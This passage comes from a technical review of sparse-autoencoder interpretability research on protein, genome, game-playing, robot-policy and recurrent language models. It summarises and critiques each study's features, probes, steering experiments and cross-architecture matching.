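In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) moved to a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies features to the structure predictor ESMFold, and used Matryoshka SAEs. This connects SAEs to a new task, but the network they decomposed is still a transformer language model. The architecture changes in ESMFold's folding module, which comes after the language model.

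Boltz-2, which predicts how a protein and the molecules that bind to it fit together, is a bigger departure from language models. It keeps a vector for each token and another for every pair of tokens, and the pair vectors help control how attention moves information between tokens. A protein of 512 amino acids has 512 token vectors and 262,144 pair vectors. A standard SAE could decompose each pair vector separately, but the number of codes would grow with the square of the sequence length, and any feature spread over the token and pair vectors would be split between two unrelated dictionaries.

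Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, instead give each token one code that has to reconstruct both kinds of vector. They first summarise a token's interactions in 128 numbers, using a singular value decomposition of the table of pairs, and append these to its ordinary 384-number vector. A BatchTopK encoder turns the result into a code h with 16,384 entries. The decoder is

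ŝᵢ = Dˢhᵢ + bˢ

ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + bᶻ,

where s is the vector for token i and z is the vector for the pair i and j.

The second line makes the strong assumption that every pair vector is the sum of a part from one token and a part from the other. Suppose amino acid a touches c, and b touches d, but a doesn't touch d and b doesn't touch c. If one direction in the pair vectors marks contact, its values for ac, bd, ad and bc should be 1, 1, 0 and 0. But if each value is a sum of separate parts, the values for ac and bd must add up to the same total as those for ad and bc. The best fit is 0.5 for all four pairs, which loses the information about which amino acids touch. The decoder can represent what sort of partners an amino acid tends to have, but specific contacts need atoms that combine the two tokens by multiplication, as in the item-position products of McCoy and colleagues.

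Migliorini and colleagues trained dictionaries on layers 33 and 64 and compared their atoms with UniProt labels. The table gives the share of labels whose best detector had an F1 of at least 0.5 on test complexes. They calculated recall over either single tokens or whole complexes.

| Detectors | Recall per token | Recall per complex |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of ESM-2's last layer | 0.8% | 19.7% |
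| Boltz-2 atoms, layer 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| Boltz-2 atoms, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

Some atoms matched the annotations very closely, with one for protease active sites scoring 0.93 on both measures and one for disulfide bonds about 0.8. But the comparison with ESM-2 changes the model, the training task and the number of candidates, as well as replacing coordinates with atoms. Boltz-2's own coordinates would be a fairer baseline, and a Boltz-2 with random weights would show whether its features depend on training, as ESM-2's do. Without these comparisons, the table shows that a dictionary can find labelled features in this architecture, but gives little evidence of how much the dictionary contributed.

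Migliorini and colleagues also used the dictionary atoms to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a molecule binds, rather than a laboratory measurement. A linear model with 291 atoms from layer 64 explained 53% of the variance on a separate set of complexes, compared with 82% on the data used to fit it. Most of the ten most influential atoms were active on the small molecule, for which there are few labels, so there is little external evidence about what those atoms mean.

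### A DNA model built mostly from convolutions

The genome model Evo 2 differs from transformer language models in both its training data and how it combines information across positions. It was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its predecessor, Evo, used long convolutions for most of the sequence processing and supplemented them with attention layers, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. Evo 2 has a broadly similar hybrid design.

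In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire describes training BatchTopK SAEs on layer 26 of Evo 2 with the Arc Institute, which developed the model. The main SAE was trained on a billion letters of DNA, half from bacteria and other organisms without a cell nucleus and half from organisms with one. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* reports that this layer has 4,096 dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter version. The atoms' index numbers run past 28,000, so there are at least about seven atoms per dimension.

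To find meaningful atoms, the researchers started with a biological concept and looked for atoms that were more active in sequences containing it. Mukherjee calls this approach concept-first in *Contrastive feature search*, whereas researchers usually start with an atom and try to work out what it means. The search found atoms for genes, the gaps between them, and several types of RNA. Some atoms corresponded to helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes. In the human genome, atoms marked coding regions, the non-coding stretches within genes, and the boundaries between them. These atoms also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, although its genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

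The best-studied atom responds to prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a defence. The atom remained active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so it can't have been recognising viral sequences there and was probably responding to the repeats on either side. The researchers took this as a sign that Evo 2 associates the location with viruses instead of memorising their DNA. That is plausible, but it also means one atom responds to at least two kinds of evidence.

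A concept-first search picks the best of many thousands of atoms for each concept, and attractive examples don't show how reliable that atom is elsewhere. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage atom on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The atom tracked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active mainly outside the prophages. After smoothing and filtering, its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79.

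This is a good result for an atom that nobody trained to detect prophages. It is also slightly conservative, because Lindsey and colleagues found 22 likely prophages that were missing from the verified list. But detecting phage DNA doesn't always require much learning. They also trained classifiers to tell viral DNA fragments from bacterial ones using the activations of several other genome models. For the second version of Nucleotide Transformer, the classifier scored 0.951 with the trained model and 0.583 when the model's weights were random. An SAE on an untrained Evo 2 might therefore also have atoms that partly follow prophages, so the untrained-model control matters more here than the zero from ESM-2 might suggest.

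*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAE atoms from Evo 2 with the model's raw activations on human DNA. The atoms were more interpretable in 42 of 55 tests, and 26 of those had an F1 above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the recovery of human features. As with ESM-2, the atoms' advantage over raw coordinates doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses superposition.

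Evo 2 is nevertheless the best evidence so far that atoms can match independent labels in a network that relies mainly on convolutions. It can't show how much convolution and attention each contribute, because the vector after layer 26 combines the results of all earlier layers of both kinds. Separating them would require an attention-only model trained on the same DNA.

### Predicting properties from atoms

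If a dictionary isolates what matters, a simple model should predict biological properties from its codes. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE codes and on ESM-2's activations for four tasks. Both sets of probes did about equally well at predicting where in the cell a protein ends up, how much heat it withstands, and whether hamster cells can produce it. The SAE probes were better in most layers at identifying local structure, such as helices.

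The result for local structure is less favourable to SAEs than it seems. An SAE code has more entries than the activation, and each entry passes through a threshold, so a linear probe on the code can fit boundaries that a linear probe on the activation can't. A random dictionary of the same size would give the probe some of the same advantage.

Haque and colleagues found a similarly small difference in a transformer that generates antibodies. A probe on the SAE codes identified which antibody region an amino acid belonged to with 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for a probe on the raw activations. Both this result and the prophage result agree with the finding from language models that SAEs seldom beat ordinary classifiers when labels are available.

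The atoms are more useful for seeing what a probe relies on. In the probe for proteins that enter the cell nucleus, Adams and colleagues found influential atoms for the known signal sequences that send them there. One detected a signal made of two short pieces separated by a variable gap. For heat resistance, many of the influential atoms just detected particular amino acids, such as glutamine, which is known to be rarer in heat-resistant proteins. This suggests a model given only the counts of each amino acid might do nearly as well as ESM-2.

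Early layers had no general atom for helices. The most influential atom in layer 4 detected proline, an amino acid often found where helices end. So an accurate probe, or an atom that matches a label, can depend on a feature that is only correlated with the property.

### Steering what the models produce

Simon and Zou tested whether atoms affect the model's output using collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They chose three atoms that follow this pattern and tested them on a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Raising the atoms' activation at the glycine also raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect repeated every three places and faded by about the fifth repeat.

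For comparison, Simon and Zou raised the three atoms that best identify glycine in general. This affected the edited position but didn't raise the probability at the hidden one. Randomly chosen atoms also had a weaker effect at the hidden position than the rhythmic atoms did. The rhythmic atoms therefore do what their activation pattern suggests, although Simon and Zou tested only a few similar sequences and a very simple pattern.

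Adams and colleagues strengthened an atom specific to one protein family and found that the predicted sequence changed least at evolutionarily conserved positions. They took this to mean that the edited model's predictions still satisfied the family's constraints. But ESM-2's top predictions presumably have the highest probability at conserved positions, so almost any moderate disturbance might change those positions least. Strengthening an unrelated atom by the same amount would test this.

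Haque and colleagues show most directly that matching a label and controlling the output can come apart. Their main model, p-IgGen, is a small transformer with four layers that writes antibody sequences from left to right. Each antibody's heavy chain includes one of six J gene segments, near the end of the part that p-IgGen generates. They trained a TopK SAE with 32 atoms per dimension, 32 of them active, and looked for atoms that predicted IGHJ4. To steer, they added an atom's direction d to the activation h with strength α,

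h* = h + αd,

and counted the J genes in 1,000 generated sequences.

None of the three best TopK atoms reliably increased the share of IGHJ4, and where they were active helps explain why. Two of them responded to amino acids that are the same in every human J gene, but only when the preceding amino acids were typical of IGHJ4. By that point p-IgGen has already generated the part that distinguishes the gene, so these atoms are good indicators of the J gene but activate too late to influence it. Haque and colleagues also suggest that the SAE may have split the gene's identity among several atoms that need to change together.

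They had more success with an ordered SAE, which trains a nested series of dictionaries so that the earliest atoms capture the broadest features. Strengthening one early atom steadily raised the share of IGHJ4 (a correlation of 0.94 with the steering strength α), and strengthening another lowered it (−0.98). The sequences still looked like antibodies by several measures. These atoms were active across much of the sequence, which made them harder to interpret. Ordered SAEs also steered two other antibody models towards a different gene, IGHJ6, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.99.

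The comparison between the two SAEs is confounded. The ordered SAE had a quarter as many atoms and was trained on about an eighteenth as many sequences. Haque and colleagues also selected its atoms differently, searching only the first 50. Some TopK atoms with broader activity and lower F1 scores might have steered just as well.

The successful steering may also have a simpler explanation. Haque and colleagues edited the last layer, after which no attention remains, so adding the same vector at every position shifts the scores of the 20 amino acids in roughly the same way throughout the sequence. IGHJ6 begins with a run of tyrosines, so a general push towards tyrosine could raise the gene's share even if the atom didn't represent it. Adding a small constant to tyrosine's score, without any SAE, would show how much of the effect this accounts for. The collagen experiment doesn't have this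 problem, because the edit was at one position and the effect appeared at another, so later layers must have carried it there.

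## Game-playing agents and robot policies

Protein and genome models learn from existing sequences. A game-playing agent can learn from rewards instead, so it needs to represent only what helps it win. One of the most closely studied agents plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on this agent and found that the dictionaries added nothing to the network's own channels.

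### Atoms against channels in Sokoban

The network has 1.29 million parameters and combines convolution with the gated memory of an LSTM. Its input is a board of 10 by 10 squares. Each of its three layers keeps a recurrent state with 32 channels at every square and updates it with 3×3 filters, so most information spreads one square at a time. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. It trained for two billion moves, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for each move.

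The SAEs decomposed the 32 numbers at each square separately. Taufeeque and colleagues tried TopK SAEs with 4 to 16 active atoms and 16 to 64 atoms per channel. They kept those that explained more than 90% of the variance and had atoms that looked interpretable when drawn on the board.

In Sokoban, the board shows which squares hold targets and boxes, and the recorded game shows which way the agent moved next. Taufeeque and colleagues used this information as ground truth to calculate F1 scores for atoms and channels. For targets and boxes, they allowed a shift of one square, because the network sometimes stores a property next to the square it concerns.

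| Property | F1 of channel | F1 of atom |
|---|---|---|
| Next move is up | About 92 | 84.1 |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 |

Atoms scored 5.9 points lower than channels on average for the four moves and nearly tied with them for targets. Their lower scores came mostly from lower recall. The atom for "left" was correct 96% of the time when active, compared with 86% for the channel, but it detected only 63% of cases, compared with the channel's 85%. This could happen if the SAE had split the feature among several atoms, or if the limit on active atoms sometimes excluded this one. A better SAE might close the gap.

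There was probably little room to improve on single channels, though. Linear probes combining all the channels scored 85.0 for "left" and 92.2 for "right", almost the same as single channels. Only the probe for "down" gained about three points. If the network had spread these features over many channels, the probes should have had a clear advantage.

The rows for solved and unsolved targets come from a single channel, which is positive for one kind of target and negative for the other. This is technically superposition, but it causes no interference because a target can't be solved and unsolved at once. One could equally call it one feature with two values.

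### A plan written in channels

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the channels to explain how the agent plans. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. Twenty showed where a box would move in a particular direction, and ten did the same for the agent. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at a square if a box will later move right from there. Another 29 combined several directions, eight gave the agent's next move, eight marked targets and other objects, and 21 had no clear meaning. The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the "path channels" that hold the plan.

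The network starts a plan by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Its filters then extend the plan. If a box is going to move right from one square, it will arrive at the next square, so a filter copies the activation there. Other filters extend the plan backwards from the target. Weaker filters extend it around corners, so the network's plans tend to follow straight lines.

Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, letting another path emerge. When two directions are active at the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

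To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. When the researchers made the negative activations at obstacles positive, the neighbouring part of the plan remained in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant plans and 49% for channels that hold immediate ones.

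They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of edits along the earlier probes' directions.

| What they edited | Success with channels | Success with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the board | 99.7% | – |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

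For box movement, the difference is within the margin of error. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which partly explains their lower score. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Four more training runs produced similar path channels and filters, so the result isn't specific to one network.

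The match between features and channels is still incomplete, because half the channels either combine directions or have no label. A regression on 17 known properties of the game predicted the activations of the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 0.66 and those of the combined channels with 0.48. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds, because the properties are binary while a channel's activation builds up gradually and can also represent rejected plans.

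The comparison with atoms covered an easier part of the network. The four channels that beat the atoms at predicting moves are the ones that copy the next move across the whole board for the output layer to read. The F1 scores provide little evidence about whether atoms would describe the combined channels better than the researchers' labels do.

### Why single channels may be enough

Sokoban has few features. The 17 properties in the regression cover the objects on the board and the future moves of boxes and the agent, while each layer has 32 channels. The network has three to six channels for each direction in which a box can move. Some are duplicates, which help a plan spread faster because each layer can extend it by another square. Others separate the next ten or so moves from later ones, so that two boxes can pass through the same square at different times. A network with too few channels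 for its features would be unlikely to use several for each direction.

Narrow layers could also discourage superposition, since the capacity calculation predicted that a 32-channel agent would store only a few more features than it has channels. But the duplicates suggest that this agent hasn't reached that limit. Small size doesn't always prevent sharing, since the smallest GRUs of Csordás and colleagues used onion codes because they were short of space. Training Sokoban agents with fewer channels would show whether they merge related features, mix unrelated ones or simply play worse.

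Convolution helps by reducing the number of features that each vector must hold. A network with a single state vector would need a separate "a box moves right from here" feature for every square on the board. A convolutional network has a vector for each square, so it can represent this feature with one channel across the whole board.

As in image networks, the activation functions (and here the gates) encourage features to align with single channels, but the convolutions do not. The agent's encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity, so there is no reason for their individual channels to be meaningful. To interpret these layers, Taufeeque and colleagues had to multiply the encoder's weights with those of the next layer. A nonlinearity doesn't guarantee clean channels, though, as the last layer of InceptionV1 shows.

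The best-supported explanation is therefore that there are few features per square, partly because of convolution. The evidence comes from one game and one type of network, and nobody has varied the number of features and the number of channels separately.

### Linear features without superposition

The Sokoban agent is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, although it gives little support for superposition. In the 2024 study, a linear probe predicted the directions of future box movements with an F1 of 86.4. To test whether the agent used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activation h along the probe's direction p:

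h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to at least α. It redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. Some failures made sense, because the agent did not push the box where it would have been trapped.

A similar probe on a convolutional agent with no recurrent state scored 84.5, so an agent can represent a plan linearly without recurrence. Probes and steering can support linearity, but superposition needs separate evidence that the features outnumber the dimensions, because each feature can have a single direction whether there are ten features in 32 dimensions or a thousand.

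Much of the evidence from chess has the same limit. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) cites McGrath and colleagues' finding that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, represents concepts such as attacks and material advantage linearly. The paper then presents a dictionary for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. This dictionary favours features on which two activations differ.

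*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer of transformers that model chess and Othello games. Linear probes could already recover many properties of the board from that layer, so the features the SAEs should find were known to be there. This makes the layer good for comparing SAE methods, but less useful for estimating how much of a network's representation is linear in general.

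### A chess transformer where atoms do better

Newer versions of Leela are transformers, with one token for each of the 64 squares. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed both the feed-forward and the attention layers of one of them. For the feed-forward layers they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation:

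z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

Here x is the layer's input and ŷ is the predicted output. The method for attention layers breaks attention into many small heads, each of which writes along a single direction.

Three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 by how consistently the features activated. Transcoder atoms averaged 4.15, attention atoms 3.73 and the network's own feed-forward units 2.05. The Sokoban result was the opposite, although both networks play board games at a high level. Playing a game well therefore doesn't by itself make a network's single units interpretable.

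The two networks differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Chess has many more concepts than Sokoban, and Leela, unlike the Sokoban network, is a transformer. The tests also differ. In Sokoban, the researchers started with an interpretable atom and looked for a channel that had the same function. The chess players judged atoms and units separately, so their scores don't show whether each good atom had a matching unit.

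Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for selected atoms and checked them against positions from real games.

| What the atom detects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A possible queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

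The knight atom is in the first layer and could reflect the input alone, since the network receives the position of every piece. The mate-threat atom is more informative, because a threat of mate depends on how several pieces interact. Its low recall may mean that other atoms cover the remaining cases, as Lin and colleagues suggest, or that the rule only loosely describes what the atom detects.

Removing atoms also changed the network's predicted moves. In one position with a mate in one, Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues steered atoms along the pathways behind these moves and traced the capture's higher probability to atoms that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. This suggests that those atoms causally affected the network's output in that position.

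As with ESM-2, the atoms' advantage over the network's own units doesn't establish superposition in Leela, and the interventions don't establish it either. Board games have small, precisely defined states, so these results may not carry over to agents that play video games from pixels, such as Atari or Procgen agents.

### Dictionaries for robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. They start from transformers pretrained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations of robot tasks. Dictionaries trained on these models therefore provide little evidence about what a network learns from reward, and many of the features in them may come from the pretraining.

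Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five such policies. Most of the SAEs used 64 active atoms and four or eight times as many atoms as dimensions. They looked for each concept's atoms by comparing activations in tasks with and without the concept, then favouring atoms that were often active. They labelled 79 concepts across the five policies, including actions such as "open" and "push", objects such as "bowl" and "stove", and spatial relations.

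The labels are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some atoms would fit a label by chance. In the policy π0.5, the top atom for "put" perfectly separated the seven tasks that involve putting something down from the three that don't. An atom that ranked the ten tasks at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing this. A dictionary for this part of π0.5 has at least 4,096 atoms, so about 34 would separate the tasks perfectly by chance.

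Tasks also differ in their objects and layouts, so an atom for "bowl" might track where the bowl usually stands. Grant and colleagues found good reason to worry about this. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into its action module during another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a physical robot, they moved the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

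### How much of the policy an SAE preserves

Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the robot still completed its task. The table averages over layers. Its last column shows how often removing a single atom they had linked to a concept did not affect success.

| Policy | Original success | Success with SAE | Variance missed by SAE | Removals with no effect |
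|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 1.8% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7.2% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 0.8% | 82% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 0.2% | 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 1.0% | 59% |

Reconstruction error poorly predicted how much an SAE would reduce a policy's success. X-VLA's SAE missed less than 1% of the variance but reduced the policy's success by almost half. OpenVLA-OFT's SAE missed nine times as much variance but reduced success by only 15 points.

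Success depended heavily on the number of active atoms. In two layers of π0.5's action module, it averaged 45% with 32 active atoms and 85% with 128, compared with 86% without an SAE. The module has 1,024 dimensions, so a code with 128 active atoms is still fairly sparse, though less sparse than the 64-atom setting assumed. The policy clearly uses more than 32 directions at a time.

Each policy produces a block of action tokens for several future moments. When Grant and colleagues averaged these tokens before encoding them, the success rate fell to 3% for π0.5 and 7% for OpenVLA-OFT. SmolVLA barely changed, and X-VLA did better than with separate tokens. They describe this as a difference between architectures, but replacing the original activations with the SAE's output also contributed. Adding only the SAE's change to the original activations restored much of the lost success in tests on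 OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. This preserves whatever the SAE missed, which makes it a better way to edit a policy but a weaker test of the dictionary.

A robot policy's output format can affect how well it works with an SAE inserted. An earlier version of OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete bins. Its SAEs explained 87–96% of the variance, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced success to zero, because small errors changed the chosen bin and then accumulated. Inserting SAEs did much less harm in the version with continuous movements. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the features are linear or sparse.

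Dictionaries also depended on the environment they were trained on. An SAE trained on X-VLA's activations in one simulated environment explained 99% of the variance in that environment at the first layer. In another environment with a different robot, it explained only 34% at the first layer and none by the middle layers. A dictionary can thus fit the activations from one set of tasks very well without learning features that the policy uses across environments.

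### Removing and strengthening atoms

Removing one atom had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. Grant and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with each concept spread over several atoms. It could also mean that many of the labelled directions are unnecessary to the policy. In one group of π0.5 tasks, removing atoms chosen for their concepts left the success rate at 93%, while removing atoms chosen because they tracked the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

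Removing a single atom could disable a policy. In most layers of the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 points or more. In almost every layer of the other three policies, fewer than 10% did. Network width did not predict this sensitivity. If removing an atom stops the robot from doing anything useful, the atom may be important, but the failure doesn't confirm its label. Some atoms with concept labels turned out to encode general movements.

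Strengthening or reversing atoms also mostly hurt performance. Reversing selected atoms to three times their normal strength lowered π0.5's success by 84 points but OpenVLA-OFT's by 6. Amplifying atoms ninefold lowered GR00T's success by 68 points, and amplifying them fivefold lowered SmolVLA's by 3. The different strengths make the policies hard to compare. Other studies found more selective effects. Grant and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues, who used SAE atoms to steer which object π0.5 picked up when it had no instruction.

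The clearest evidence for linear features came from an experiment that replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words and added a direction for the missing goal. With a single direction added in an early layer of its language model, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 with a random direction of the same size and 139 with the true instruction. In a later layer, it succeeded 74 times with the full direction and 64 times with a direction built from 32 SAE atoms, so the atoms captured most of a signal that the policy can use.

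The same method did not work on every policy. Adding a single direction failed in all 150 attempts with SmolVLA, but adding a different vector at each word position succeeded in 26 of 50. X-VLA and GR00T also responded to separate vectors for each position, while OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded. An atom for a goal may therefore need to include token position, or the goal may need several atoms. These experiments tested only learned goals in familiar scenes.

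### Atoms that predict success and failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) asked whether atoms could give early warning of failure. They recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks, of which 51.6% succeeded, and trained an SAE on the model's first layer. The dictionary had only 2,048 atoms for 4,096 dimensions, so it can't show superposition, even if its atoms are meaningful.

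A classifier on the atoms scored 0.81 at separating failures from successes, and one on the raw activations scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rogers and colleagues also restarted the simulator from saved moments to estimate when recovery became unlikely. Before that point, the scores were 0.71 for atoms and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping margins of error. As with proteins, the atoms preserved useful information but did not clearly improve prediction.

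Of the 30 attempts that activated one atom most strongly, 29 failed. This atom was often active while the gripper stayed almost still near its target. Another atom tracked carrying an object towards a basket, and 28 of the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly succeeded. A vision-language model described 12 combinations of atom and task. Using these descriptions to identify new video clips gave an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions.

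Task difficulty could explain part of this. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so an atom that only recognised that scene would have about 26 failures among its top 30 attempts. This explanation is less likely for the atom with 29 failures, because it was active in four tasks.

The length of the attempts introduces another bias. Rogers and colleagues ranked attempts by an atom's highest average activation over any 40 steps. Failed attempts ran to the 520-step limit, while successful ones ended earlier and so had fewer chances to reach a high value. Comparing attempts over the same number of steps, within the same task, would show how much of each atom's record reflects the robot's behaviour.

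## Matching features between transformers and recurrent language models

Agents and robot policies differ from language models in data, training and often architecture, so any difference in their features has several possible causes. Differences between a transformer and a recurrent language model have fewer possible causes, because both models can be trained on the same text and tested on the same passages. Researchers train SAEs on both models and look for pairs of atoms, one from each model, that respond to the same inputs.

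Researchers can match atoms from a transformer and a recurrent model by comparing when they are active, because both models process the same tokens. Each atom has a list of activations, one per token, and two atoms match if their lists rise and fall together. Researchers can't compare the atoms' directions, as Paulo and Belrose did for two SAEs on one model, because the coordinates of two separately trained models have no relation to each other. A feature for French text could lie along any direction in either model.

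### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also use the same tokens and have residual streams of 768 dimensions. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with an L1 penalty after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, with 24,576 atoms per layer. They then recorded every atom's activations on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia atom i, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba atom j in any layer:

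ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where v is an atom's list of activations. The average was 0.74. That figure means little alone, because two SAEs trained on the same network also disagree, so they made two further comparisons.

| Pythia atoms compared with | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another random seed | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
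| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and replacing attention with a recurrent state lowers it by only 0.02 more. Most of the total shortfall of 0.26 therefore comes from the method, though without the two seed comparisons one might have attributed all of it to the architecture.

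The gap of 0.02 is probably a slight underestimate. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia atom had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba and 295,000 in the other Pythia model. The best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. The effect is unlikely to be large, since neighbouring layers share many features.

Chance can't explain the matches. Suppose an atom is active on 100 of the million tokens, and each of the 590,000 candidates is active on its own 100 randomly chosen tokens. The best candidate would typically share two tokens with the atom, which gives a correlation of about 0.02.

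When Wang and colleagues correlated individual feed-forward units in Pythia with internal activations in Mamba, the best correlations were near zero. This is a weak baseline, though, because Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so the two sets of units have different roles. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that only 1–5% of units match even between transformers trained from different seeds.

RWKV-169M, another recurrent model, gave results similar to Mamba's, with slightly lower correlations. The finding therefore isn't specific to one recurrent design, although all the models are small by current standards.

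### Single tokens and harder features

The closest matches are mostly the simplest features. More than 30% of Pythia atoms had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, and most of the pairs with correlations near 1 responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Atoms with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

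It isn't clear how much of the 0.74 reflects learning, because Wang and colleagues compared only trained models. Two models with the same tokens can both have an atom that activates on commas without having learned much else. Heap and colleagues found many such single-token atoms even in untrained transformers, so an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba might also match fairly well.

For complex features, the correlation can understate the agreement. Two atoms might both respond to legal language, but one more strongly to contracts and the other to court rulings. Complex features also match less well between two transformers, so the second Pythia model serves as a baseline. For more than 60% of Pythia atoms, the best match in Mamba correlated about as strongly as the best match in the other Pythia model. For 90%, the difference between the two correlations was between −0.22 and 0.14. Any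 features that Mamba lacks should be among the atoms with the largest drops in correlation, so those atoms would be worth examining individually.

The depth of the matches is better evidence of learned structure. An atom in Pythia's layer l usually matched one near Mamba's layer 2l, which is the same relative depth. Token identity doesn't obviously explain this order, because it is available throughout the network. The correspondence was looser near the input, where Mamba's first seven layers matched mainly Pythia's first three. Mamba seems to use slightly more of its depth for simple features.

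### The same task by a different route

Similar atoms don't imply similar computations. Wang and colleagues also studied induction, in which a model reads text of the form "A B … A" and predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a later head finds the position after the earlier A and copies the token at that position, B.

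Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer first mixes the latest four tokens with a short convolution, then updates its recurrent state h:

cᵢ = SiLU(Conv(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₃))

hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ).

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. F_a sets how much of the old state remains, and F_b sets what the layer adds.

To find where Mamba stores the pair, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its computation with values from a text that had a different token in place of B. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 points. No other layer had an effect of more than about 2 points. They then replaced the input to that state at one position at a time. The score fell by 9 to 17 points when they replaced the input at the token after B, and hardly changed when they replaced it at any other position.

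Mamba therefore writes the pair into its state one token late, even though the convolution already has access to both A and B at the position of B. The same delay appeared in a task that involves remembering people's names. Wang and colleagues don't know why it occurs.

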